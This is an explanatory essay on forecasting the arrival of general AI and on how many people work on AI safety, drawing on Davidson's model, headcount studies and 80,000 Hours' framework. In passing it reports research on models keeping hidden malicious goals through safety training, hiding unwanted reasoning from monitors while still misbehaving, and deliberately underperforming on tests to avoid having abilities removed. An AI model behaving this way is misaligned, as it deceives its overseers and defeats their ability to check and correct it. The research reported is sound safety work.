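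1 − (299 + 159)/(299 + 159 + 40) = 1 − 458/498 ≈ 8%

This matches Davidson's central estimate for researcher-years, which is twice his estimate for calendar years. The chance rises less than the pace of research does, because a faster-growing field has also had more failures. The chance would be about 3% if AI research grew by 3% a year, and about 11% if it grew by 21% a year.

The number of researchers doesn't appear in the calculation. A field of 500 people and a field of 50,000 get the same forecast if they have grown at the same rate for the same time. The forecaster also doesn't need to know what share of AI research is relevant to general AI, as long as that share stays constant, because the relevant total then grows at the same rate as the whole.

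In this model, a small number of researchers is therefore reassuring only if it stays small. If the number stops growing, each 1% increase in the total research done so far takes longer than the one before, so the chance of success in any one year gradually falls.

The relevant share has probably risen since 2020, as much of the field has moved to working on language models. If so, the relevant effort has grown faster than the number of AI papers.

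### Cheap doublings

The following illustration is not Davidson's. Suppose that the effort needed for general AI is equally likely to fall in any of the roughly 30 doublings between one researcher-year and a billion. A field that has already spent 10,000 researcher-years without success has 16.6 doublings left, so its next doubling has a 1 in 16.6 chance of success, or 6%. A field that has spent a million without success has ten left, so its next doubling has a 10% chance.

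| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the next doubling succeeds | 6% | 10% |
| Current researchers | 500 | 50,000 |
| Time to double the total, at constant staffing | 20 years | 20 years |
| Time to double the total, with ten times the staff | 2 years | 2 years |
| Extra people needed for ten times the staff | 4,500 | 450,000 |

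The small field has a lower chance of success per doubling, but its next doubling takes only a hundredth as much work. Each researcher-year in the small field is therefore about 60 times as likely to succeed. It is also much easier to find 4,500 extra people than 450,000. One large technology company could hire 4,500 people or move them from other projects.

Raising the staff from 500 to 5,000 would increase the chance of success over 20 years from 6% to 21%, much less than tenfold. The 5,000 people would add 100,000 researcher-years to the 10,000 the small field had already accumulated, which is about three and a half doublings. But the chance would rise fastest at the start, because the first doubling would take only two years. Someone who had looked at the 500 researchers and concluded that there were decades to prepare would have little time to reconsider.

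The forecast depends on the range of research effort that general AI is assumed to need. If it were certain to need at least a million researcher-years, the small field would have no chance of success in its next doubling, and its size would be reassuring. But some technologies in the past took little effort to develop, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can be certain of such a minimum. Large efforts have also failed, so there is reason not to expect an early success either.

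### Diminishing returns

Davidson based his use of percentages on a historical pattern. Economists, including Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", have found that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If it takes twice as many people to produce the same percentage improvement, each person contributes half as much.

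An equation from the economist Charles Jones describes how this works:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, perhaps by giving them better tools, and negative if progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

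If φ is below 1, as the evidence suggests, technology rises in proportion to total past effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Doubling the total effort then quadruples the level of technology if φ is 0.5, but raises it by only 41% if φ is −1. In both cases, a workforce of constant size takes longer each time to double the level of technology, so the percentage rate of progress slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

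A recent example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated how much work these had taken by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by asking an AI model. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

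A 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so the whole effort took only roughly 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. But the 16 hours per 1% gain is an average, and the later gains may have taken much longer than the early ones. METR also let six AI models try to improve the program, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The models started with a version that people had already optimised heavily, and contributed little.

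*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. It responds to several well-known researchers who had said that agents could contribute to advanced research but picked only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the lowest branches will be very productive on a fresh tree and almost useless on one that people have already picked. A thousand such robots would strip the lower branches sooner without reaching any higher. This would fit the agents' poor results in the speedrun, and it is a reason not to assume that a burst of progress by agents will last.

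### Effort against difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the relationship between effort and difficulty as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. The rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if optimization power doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows by a third.

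A small team has little optimization power, but it can still advance quickly if recalcitrance is low, and recalcitrance can fall suddenly when someone finds a missing idea. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance helps organise the problem, but it can't produce a date unless someone measures both quantities, which nobody knows how to do well.

Research effort can grow because companies hire more people, or because AI takes over some of the research. If AI does the research, each improvement can increase the effort available for the next one. Bostrom was particularly interested in this possibility because it could speed up progress much more than hiring would.

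*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, distinguishes feedback loops from "self-sustaining acceleration", two ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever something a system produces helps to improve that system later. AI has had such loops for a long time, as most technologies have. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer, because it requires AI to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. In a note on the METR website (2026), two of the co-authors say they wanted to know whether AI's already rapid progress was likely to accelerate.

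Progress won't necessarily accelerate once AI does all of the research, though some writers assume it must. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 50% faster but the next doubling twice as hard. Each doubling will then take a third longer than the last. If each doubling made research three times as fast, and the next was still twice as hard, the next would take a third less time. Cunningham and his co-authors derive the condition for acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%.

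*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between the strength of the feedback and how quickly further progress gets harder, and expresses it as a single number. This number works much like the reproduction number of a disease. In a simplified example where it is 0.5, a 10% gain in one generation of AI helps to produce a further 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, adding up to about 20%. If the number were above 1, each gain would lead to a larger one.

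In the paper's model, AI can cross this threshold before anyone can see progress speeding up, so a lack of visible acceleration would not prove safety. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a clear warning before preparing. Progress can also be rapid without AI crossing the threshold, for example because companies are spending more, so today's fast progress doesn't prove that acceleration is self-sustaining.

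### Researchers or computing power

Davidson also ran his model with computing power in place of people. He counted each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system as a trial. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%, mainly because computing power was growing quickly. He expected the price of a given amount of computing to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest systems to rise.

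To connect the two versions of the model, Davidson needed to know how much extra computing power would have the same effect as a given increase in research. He took his estimate from an OpenAI study of programs that recognise objects in photographs. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given level of accuracy by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power. Total AI researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

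That makes research look more important, but computing power doubles much more often. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, they take more than six years to double, during which the stock of chips would double about 11 times. At Davidson's exchange rate, those 11 doublings would equal a little over two doublings of research, so chips would contribute about twice as much as researchers.

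This comparison is rough. The total stock of chips differs from the computing power that goes into the largest system, and one study of image recognition may be a poor guide to language models. The exchange rate also attributes all improvement in algorithms to researchers, although they needed chips to test them. If researchers are already waiting for chips, hiring more researchers does little to speed up progress.

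Anthropic and the Redwood Research employee disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of progress. Their disagreement is partly about the relative importance of people and computing power, since making researchers faster helps less the more progress depends on chips. Their estimates differed by a large factor, so this question is far from settled.

AI agents are also making the two harder to separate. Anthropic says its staff wrote their own code in the company's early days, then used chatbots for short pieces, and later had agents that could write entire files. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory's "effective" workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as it automates research. Even if that prediction is too high, a company with enough chips can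 now use them for some of the work it once had to hire people to do.

Davidson's forecast combined the three versions of his model. He initially gave 30% weight to each and 10% to the possibility that general AI is impossible, then adjusted the weights because it had not been built by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. With inputs he considered extreme but reasonable, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

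### Objections to the model

Davidson's result depends largely on his choice of first-trial probability, which he accepts is subjective. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that a different set of comparisons could lead to a very different conclusion. Davidson's reviewers suggested several, including immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Davidson thinks that several weak comparisons together can rule out extreme values, and he would find it hard to defend anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. With calendar years as the trials, that still gives probabilities from 0.5% to 12%, so the model is more useful for challenging very confident views than for producing a precise forecast.

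The model also treats the chance of success as the same in every trial, although nobody could have built general AI in 1957. Davidson responded by testing versions in which researchers must solve several independent problems. This makes early success very unlikely, but after a few decades the results are within a factor of two of the simple model's. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%, requiring researchers to solve two problems instead of one raised the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it moved some probability from the early years to later ones.

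This reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many problems remain. Suppose researchers have worked on three independent problems since 1956 and solved none. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability, each has only a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all three by then is 0.8%. Researchers who think general AI needs several separate breakthroughs therefore have a consistent reason to expect it later than Davidson does. They would need to show that the problems are independent, since one new method might solve two of them.

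Another worry is that the same method would assign a sizeable probability to almost any goal, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be very different. People looked for the philosopher's stone for centuries, no serious scientific field is looking for it now, and it is probably impossible. But we know general intelligence can exist because humans have it. He is less able to answer the objection that his method can barely distinguish between similar goals. A slightly easier or harder definition of general AI might not change his inputs, though it could change the actual arrival date by years.

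Davidson also acknowledges that his model treats growth in the number of researchers only as a cause of progress. Growth can also be a sign of progress, because people join a field when its results look promising. Levin and Maas reasoned similarly about low spending in 2020. The model raises the forecast too little if growth is partly a response to good results, but overestimates how much useful work the new researchers will do if they are joining because of hype.

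The forecast's largest omission is what language models can do and how quickly they are improving. Davidson left this out deliberately, since the person in isolation has never heard of language models. He meant the forecast as a starting point that people should adjust for such evidence. In 2021 he thought the weaknesses of existing systems were a reason to lower the probability for the next few years. The evidence about AI's abilities has changed greatly since then, and it now deserves more weight than the starting point.

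### The forecast after 2021

Some of Davidson's assumptions about growth quickly became outdated. His conservative forecast assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power, and his central forecast assumed $1 billion. By Sam Altman's account, GPT-4 passed the conservative figure in 2023, about 13 years early.

Davidson had also calculated how his forecast would change if general AI hadn't arrived by 2025. His central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years were left. But that calculation kept his original assumptions about growth, so 4.6% is not a sensible forecast to adopt now.

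Past growth in research effort lowers an updated forecast if general AI has not arrived, while faster future growth raises it. As a rough illustration with invented growth rates, suppose the total relevant research effort grew tenfold between 2020 and 2026. In the researcher-year version of the model, this equals about 55 ordinary years of research. Since general AI by Davidson's definition did not arrive, the model adds about 55 failures to the earlier total. The chance of success between 2026 and 2036 is then about 10% if effort grows tenfold again, but only about 2% if growth slows to the ordinary 4.3% a year.

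The fivefold difference between those results comes entirely from what happens to research effort after 2026. A forecaster would have to predict how long companies can keep increasing their spending, whether chip factories and power stations can keep up, and how much of the research AI agents will take over.

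## How few people work on safety, and what follows from it

The faster research on general AI grows, the less time there is to make it safe. How much people can do in that time depends partly on how many work on safety now. The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that estimates about 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on safety count as one. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

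### Guessing the size of 67 organisations

The analyst listed 67 active organisations that do technical work and estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and its published research. Each final figure was an "intuitive guess", and together they add up to 604 people. The largest figure is 50, for the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of the organisations have ten people or fewer, and many are university research groups.

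The analyst's figures for the large companies are surprisingly low: 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, for a total of 90, or 15% of the field. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. The analyst explained that the figures covered teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

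Another reader noticed that the analyst's figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 the analyst thought that fewer than 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2016, but the 2025 analysis put the 2016 number above 100. If the analyst keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, there are probably more to find. The reader suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than the 2025 count, or between about 900 and 1,200.

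Part of that revision, though, comes from a changed assumption. In 2022 the analyst assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily. In 2025 the analyst assumed that each had always been its present size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. That change would have raised the figures for early years even if the analyst had found nobody new, so the reader's correction may be too large.

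There are other reasons to think the count is too low. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out that the 2025 analysis covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. The nonprofit estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, though not all of them work on the risk that AI systems will seek power.

The assumption that organisations never change size also affects the growth rate. The analyst fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical staff grew by 21% a year. The true rate was probably higher, because this estimate includes only growth from new organisations. Growing from 300 people to 600 in three years is a rate of 26% a year.

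The comparison with 2022 can overstate growth if the analyst searched more thoroughly the second time. Non-technical staff apparently grew fivefold in three years, or 71% a year, and some of that increase must come from better searching. But the field clearly did grow. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300, although people can add a label to a profile without changing their work.

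### Safety staff at the leading companies

A newer estimate of the number of safety staff inside the companies is much higher. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Parmy Olson reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

The companies had declined to give Olson any numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a fault. Its definition of safety covered security and protecting users' mental health as well as aligning AI with human values.

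Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times as many as the 2025 analysis did. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and DeepMind also thought their numbers were too low. None of the three gave a figure of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether 373 is slightly too low or wrong by a factor of five.

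The ratio of capability staff to safety staff depends on who is counted in each group. A narrow count of safety staff is the 85 people the 2025 analysis lists at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI (it doesn't list xAI). A broad count is Glass.ai's 373. A narrow count of capability staff would include only researchers who make models more capable. Nobody outside the companies knows how many there are, so the table assumes a fifth of the 11,000 employees. The broad count includes everyone who isn't safety staff, including salespeople and lawyers.

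| | 2,200 capability researchers (assumed) | All other employees |
|---|---|---|
| **85 safety staff** | 26 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| **373 safety staff** | 6 to 1 | 28 to 1 |

Comparing a narrow count with a broad one can give 128 to 1, which a critic could cite to make the companies look careless, or 6 to 1, which a defender could cite. Using narrow counts for both gives 26 to 1, and using broad counts for both gives 28 to 1. These last two figures are close partly by luck, because their agreement depends on the assumed fifth, but a ratio between 15 and 50 to 1 is more defensible than either extreme.

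Ratios for the whole field vary even more. AI Impacts invited about 33 times as many people to its latest survey as there are technical safety researchers (604), and O'Donovan and colleagues invited about 165 times as many to theirs. The second list is broader, and neither excludes safety researchers. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* notes that existing measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs requiring very different levels of skill, so a ratio based on one of those measures would be even less informative.

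Some companies could be counted as doing either safety or capability research. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, intends to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its reported funding at $8 billion. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, that would pay for 8,000 researcher-years, or more than 13 times as much work as 604 people do in a year. Safety would look far less neglected if this money were counted as safety funding, but counting it as capability funding would barely change the comparison because other companies already spend so much.

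Many of the people who publish figures on safety research want it to grow. 80,000 Hours encourages its readers to work in the field. CSET produced the estimate that about 2% of AI papers are on safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a major advocate of AI safety. This is a reason to check the definitions behind the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

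### What one more person is worth

Whether 600 or even 3,000 people is too few depends on the job. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. A commenter on the 2025 analysis used ChatGPT to look up the size of earlier scientific projects and got about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project. On this basis, a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader replied that having too few people working on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

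80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* takes a different approach. It asks how much good one more person would do, and divides the answer into three parts:

- **Importance:** how much good it does to solve each 1% of the problem
- **Tractability:** what percentage of the problem a 1% increase in effort would solve
- **Neglectedness:** by what percentage one more person increases the effort

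80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Written as fractions, the three parts multiply together like this:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

Suppose solving a problem completely would save a million lives, and a 1% increase in effort would solve 0.1% of it, saving 1,000 lives. If 600 people work on the problem, one more person increases the effort by a sixth of 1% and saves about 167 lives. If 6,000 people work on it and nothing else is different, one more person saves about 17.

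The formula is true by definition, because the middle terms cancel. People can dispute the claim that "nothing else is different", meaning that a 1% increase in effort achieves as much in a large field as in a small one. If that claim is right, the field has logarithmic returns, which means each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. Going from 600 people to 1,200 would then help as much as going from 6,000 to 12,000.

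With logarithmic returns, adding 100 people to 600 produces about nine times as much progress as adding them to 6,000:

ln(700/600) ÷ ln(6,100/6,000) = 0.1542 ÷ 0.0165 ≈ 9.3

Other patterns of returns give different answers.

| If progress is proportional to | Progress from adding 100 people to 600, compared with adding them to 6,000 |
|---|---|
| The number of people | The same |
| The square root of the number of people | 3 times as much |
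| The logarithm of the number of people | 9 times as much |

80,000 Hours thinks that logarithmic returns are the most likely pattern. Returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, so the second thousand people achieve less than the first thousand. But that would also be true if returns grew with the square root of the number of people. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, with very little justification.

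A better reason to assume logarithmic returns is uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. Davidson counted each 1% increase in research as one trial for the same reason. This reasoning applies better to a search for a missing idea than to a known list of jobs. For example, if a thousand AI systems each need a month of testing, the 900th tester is about as useful as the first.

The exact size of the safety field matters less than how large the risk from AI is. If returns are logarithmic and the true number of people in 2025 was 50% to 100% higher than the count, each extra person is worth a third to a half less than the count implies. People's estimates of the risk differ by far more than that.

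If the four companies in Olson's column moved 100 employees from other work to safety, their safety staff would grow by 27% and the rest of their workforce would shrink by less than 1%. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on who moves, since a salesperson can't easily become a safety researcher.

80,000 Hours warns that people must use the same definition of a problem when they count who works on it and when they judge its importance. It would be a mistake to count only the 604 technical researchers but include the importance of every risk from AI, because other people work on many of those risks. Someone could make almost any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly enough.

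### Fields too small to work

Each new researcher might at first add more than the one before. A researcher working alone has nobody to check a proof or help build a tool. If progress rose with the square of the number of people, the first five would produce 25 units and the next five 75, so each person in the second group would add three times as much on average. Adding one person to a tiny field could then do less good than adding one to a medium-sized field.

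80,000 Hours accepts that this might happen on a very small scale, but isn't sure even of that, because the first people to study a problem also find out whether it is easier than everyone thought. A field of 600 people is probably past that stage, since it has dozens of organisations and newcomers can learn from existing researchers.

Some subjects within the field are still tiny. The 2025 analysis lists eight people working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, and one person working on the safety of brain-like general AI. Much of the rest of the field studies language models, and part of that work may be useless if general AI comes from some other approach. 80,000 Hours replies that new systems would probably share some important features with today's, and that an experienced research community could adapt. It adds that some policies would help whatever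 the technology. Laws that protect whistleblowers are one example.

Joining a field with only one researcher may be a risky career choice, but a funder who could bring in ten people at once might achieve much more.

### Whether neglect is a sign that a problem is minor

Perhaps few people work on safety because informed people have decided that it doesn't matter much. This is a serious objection to the framework, because neglect would then be evidence that the problem is less important. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only if people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons.

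A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose there are 200 possible problems, 100 of them serious and 100 so minor that solving them would achieve nothing, and that society neglects 40 of the serious problems and 90 of the minor ones.

| | Neglected | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems | 40 | 60 |
| Minor problems | 90 | 10 |
| Share that are serious | 31% | 86% |

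A neglected problem is much less likely to be serious than a crowded one. But if each neglected problem has 600 people working on it and each crowded one has 6,000, an extra 100 people achieve nine times as much on a serious neglected problem as on a serious crowded one. After allowing for the chance that the problem is minor, they still do about three times as much good on a neglected problem as on a crowded one.

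If society were better at noticing serious problems and neglected only ten of them, 10% of neglected problems would be serious, compared with 90% of crowded ones. The advantage of working on neglected problems would then almost entirely disappear. So the objection succeeds if society is good enough at finding the problems that matter, but 80,000 Hours doubts that it is. AI researchers neglected deep learning for a long time, so their judgement about which subjects deserve attention isn't always reliable.

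Most researchers who answer surveys want more work on safety, so they evidently don't think it is trivial. They may neglect it because most of the benefits go to other people. A company whose chatbot insults customers will lose sales, so it has a strong reason to fix the chatbot. But a company that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't buy anything or vote.

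Safety may also attract few people because it is hard. 80,000 Hours compares it to ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think this would be very difficult. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most respondents thought alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was harder than other problems in AI. If they are right, extra people will achieve less than the small number now working on safety suggests, though the problem may still be important enough to justify the effort.

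The claim that safety work is premature has weakened. When Ng made his Mars comparison, he had no idea how to do useful work on the problem, but researchers now have systems to experiment on. Anthropic's researchers, for example, gave AI models simple malicious goals and found that the models could keep those goals through the best available safety training while appearing harmless. The results may not apply to much more capable systems, but researchers can at least start learning which methods fail.

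### Safety work in ordinary products

AI companies could argue that counting safety teams misses most of the safety work they do. Semafor quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that more and more of the company thinks about safety issues "all the time". If the roughly 10,600 other employees in Olson's column spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would equal more than 1,000 full-time safety workers, nearly three times the 373 Glass.ai found.

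Some safety methods are part of making a product. Developers train most leading language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to teach it to give answers they would rate highly. Anthropic also trains Claude to revise answers that break a written set of principles. The engineers who do this may not belong to a safety team, and they would do much of it even if nobody were worried about general AI, because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions.

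80,000 Hours calls this kind of contribution indirect effort, and thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. In its framework, people can leave indirect effort out of the headcount if they account for it under tractability. If product teams have already tried the promising ideas, doubling the number of dedicated safety researchers will solve less of what remains.

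Commercial pressure works best at getting companies to fix faults that customers can see. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to take control of the house, but they might buy one that behaved well until it had a chance to take control. Training can make hidden faults like this worse. OpenAI researchers found that models trained not to think about unwanted actions in their written reasoning could leave such thoughts out and still misbehave. A product team that checked only the reasoning would believe it had solved the problem.

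Product work therefore addresses some safety problems much more than others. The 10% in the example above could all go to faults that customers notice, and none to faults that may only appear in far more capable systems.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety work may bring dangerous AI closer. Training a model on human feedback makes it more obedient but also a better product, which brings in money for the next model. Interpretability research could show how to prevent deception, but it could also help engineers find and fix the causes of a model's bad reasoning.

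*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* takes the objection further. It criticises 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, because some of the jobs looked like policy lobbying or engineering support, and because OpenAI's rapid scaling had led Google and others to copy and compete with it. On this view, people who join these companies to make AI safer can end up helping them race.

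Whether a project helps depends on whether it speeds up safeguards more than it speeds up general AI. Suppose a team's work brings a necessary safeguard six months closer and general AI two months closer. The safeguard has gained four months on general AI. If the two numbers were swapped, the safeguard would have lost four months and the team would have made things worse, even though the number of safety researchers would be the same.

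Many safety researchers would answer that they need access to advanced models to learn how to control them, and that companies would build those models anyway. This argument is more convincing for a team that tests whether a finished model is dangerous than for one that makes the model more useful. 80,000 Hours recommends prioritizing technologies that improve safety more than capabilities. But nobody can measure both effects precisely, and a researcher paid by an AI company has an obvious reason to be optimistic about the balance.

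This objection affects the advice about working on safety more than the count of people who do it. It is a reason to care which safety work people do and where, but it doesn't settle whether the field needs more people.

### Handing the work to AI

AI may also make the number of human researchers matter less. If agents can do most of Anthropic's engineering, they could presumably run safety experiments too. With thousands of agents, 600 people might accomplish as much as 6,000 people without them. According to 80,000 Hours, safety research already relies heavily on AI.

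The same agents also speed up capability research. If everyone becomes three times as productive, there are still 28 other employees for each member of the safety staff. Automation improves the balance only if it helps safety research more than capability research. It might do that in testing, since agents can write and run thousands of test scenarios. It might help capability research more where results are easy to measure. Engineers can find out in a day whether a change made training faster, but may need much longer to find out whether a new method stops a model from deceiving people.

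Researchers also have to trust the systems they use. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI, found evidence that some leading models did worse on maths tests than they could have when they had information suggesting that good results would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. A model that held back in safety research could produce plausible work with the important part missing. People would have to check that work, and checking could become the main job of human safety researchers, which would be a reason to want more of them.

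As agents take over more work, how a company divides its computing power becomes a better measure of its priorities than how it divides its staff, because agents can't do safety research if the chips are used for something else. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but it broke up the team within a year.

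### Whether there will be time

The argument for reassurance depends on people having time to prepare once the effort on general AI grows. That effort has now grown, so we can see how quickly safety research has responded.

Technical safety research grew slowly between 2010 and 2020, then much faster as language models improved. Of the organisations in the 2025 analysis, 30 were founded in 2023 or later, and they account for 243 of the 604 people. Non-technical work also accelerated around 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Sceptics were therefore right that people would pay more attention to safety when AI became more impressive.

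But capability research seems to have grown faster than safety research. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's total staff grew nearly 18-fold between late 2023 and September 2026, though Anthropic is an extreme case and many of its employees aren't researchers. One reader of the 2025 analysis guessed that capability research across the field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, but there is little evidence for this.

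If capability staff grow by 40% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio between them doubles in about five years. If the rates are 30% and 26%, it takes 22 years. Both pairs of rates fit the available evidence, so safety is probably falling behind in staff, but nobody knows how quickly.

Falling behind matters more for some kinds of safety work than for others. If every new model needs its own tests, safety staff have to keep up with the number of models. But if someone discovers a reliable way to give an AI system safe goals, every company can use it. For that kind of discovery, the total amount of safety research matters more than its ratio to other AI research.

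Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for general AI takes 10,000 researcher-years of technical work.

| Safety researchers in the first year | Growth in staff | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | None | 17 years |
| 600 | 21% a year | 8 years |
| 1,200 | None | 8 years |
| 1,200 | 21% a year | 5 years |

Whether 600 people are enough depends on when general AI arrives. Eight years of work starting in 2026 would finish in 2034. That would leave time to spare if general AI arrived in 2042, the 50% date in AI Impacts' latest survey, but would be four years too late if it arrived in 2030. If the field keeps growing, doubling its size immediately would save less than three years.

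Steady growth also makes underestimating the total work less serious. If the work took 100,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000, a field of 600 people would need 167 years at constant size, but only about 19 if it grew by 21% a year. But the growing field would need more than 20,000 researchers by the end, and someone would have to train them. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not be able to lead a project until the early 2030s.

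Adding people can't shorten every part of the work. A government may need years to pass a law and set up a regulator, and some faults in a system only show up after long use. Olson points out in Mint that the nuclear, aviation and drug industries built their safety rules over decades, often after catastrophic failures. If the first catastrophic failure of a general AI were permanent, nobody could learn from it in the same way.
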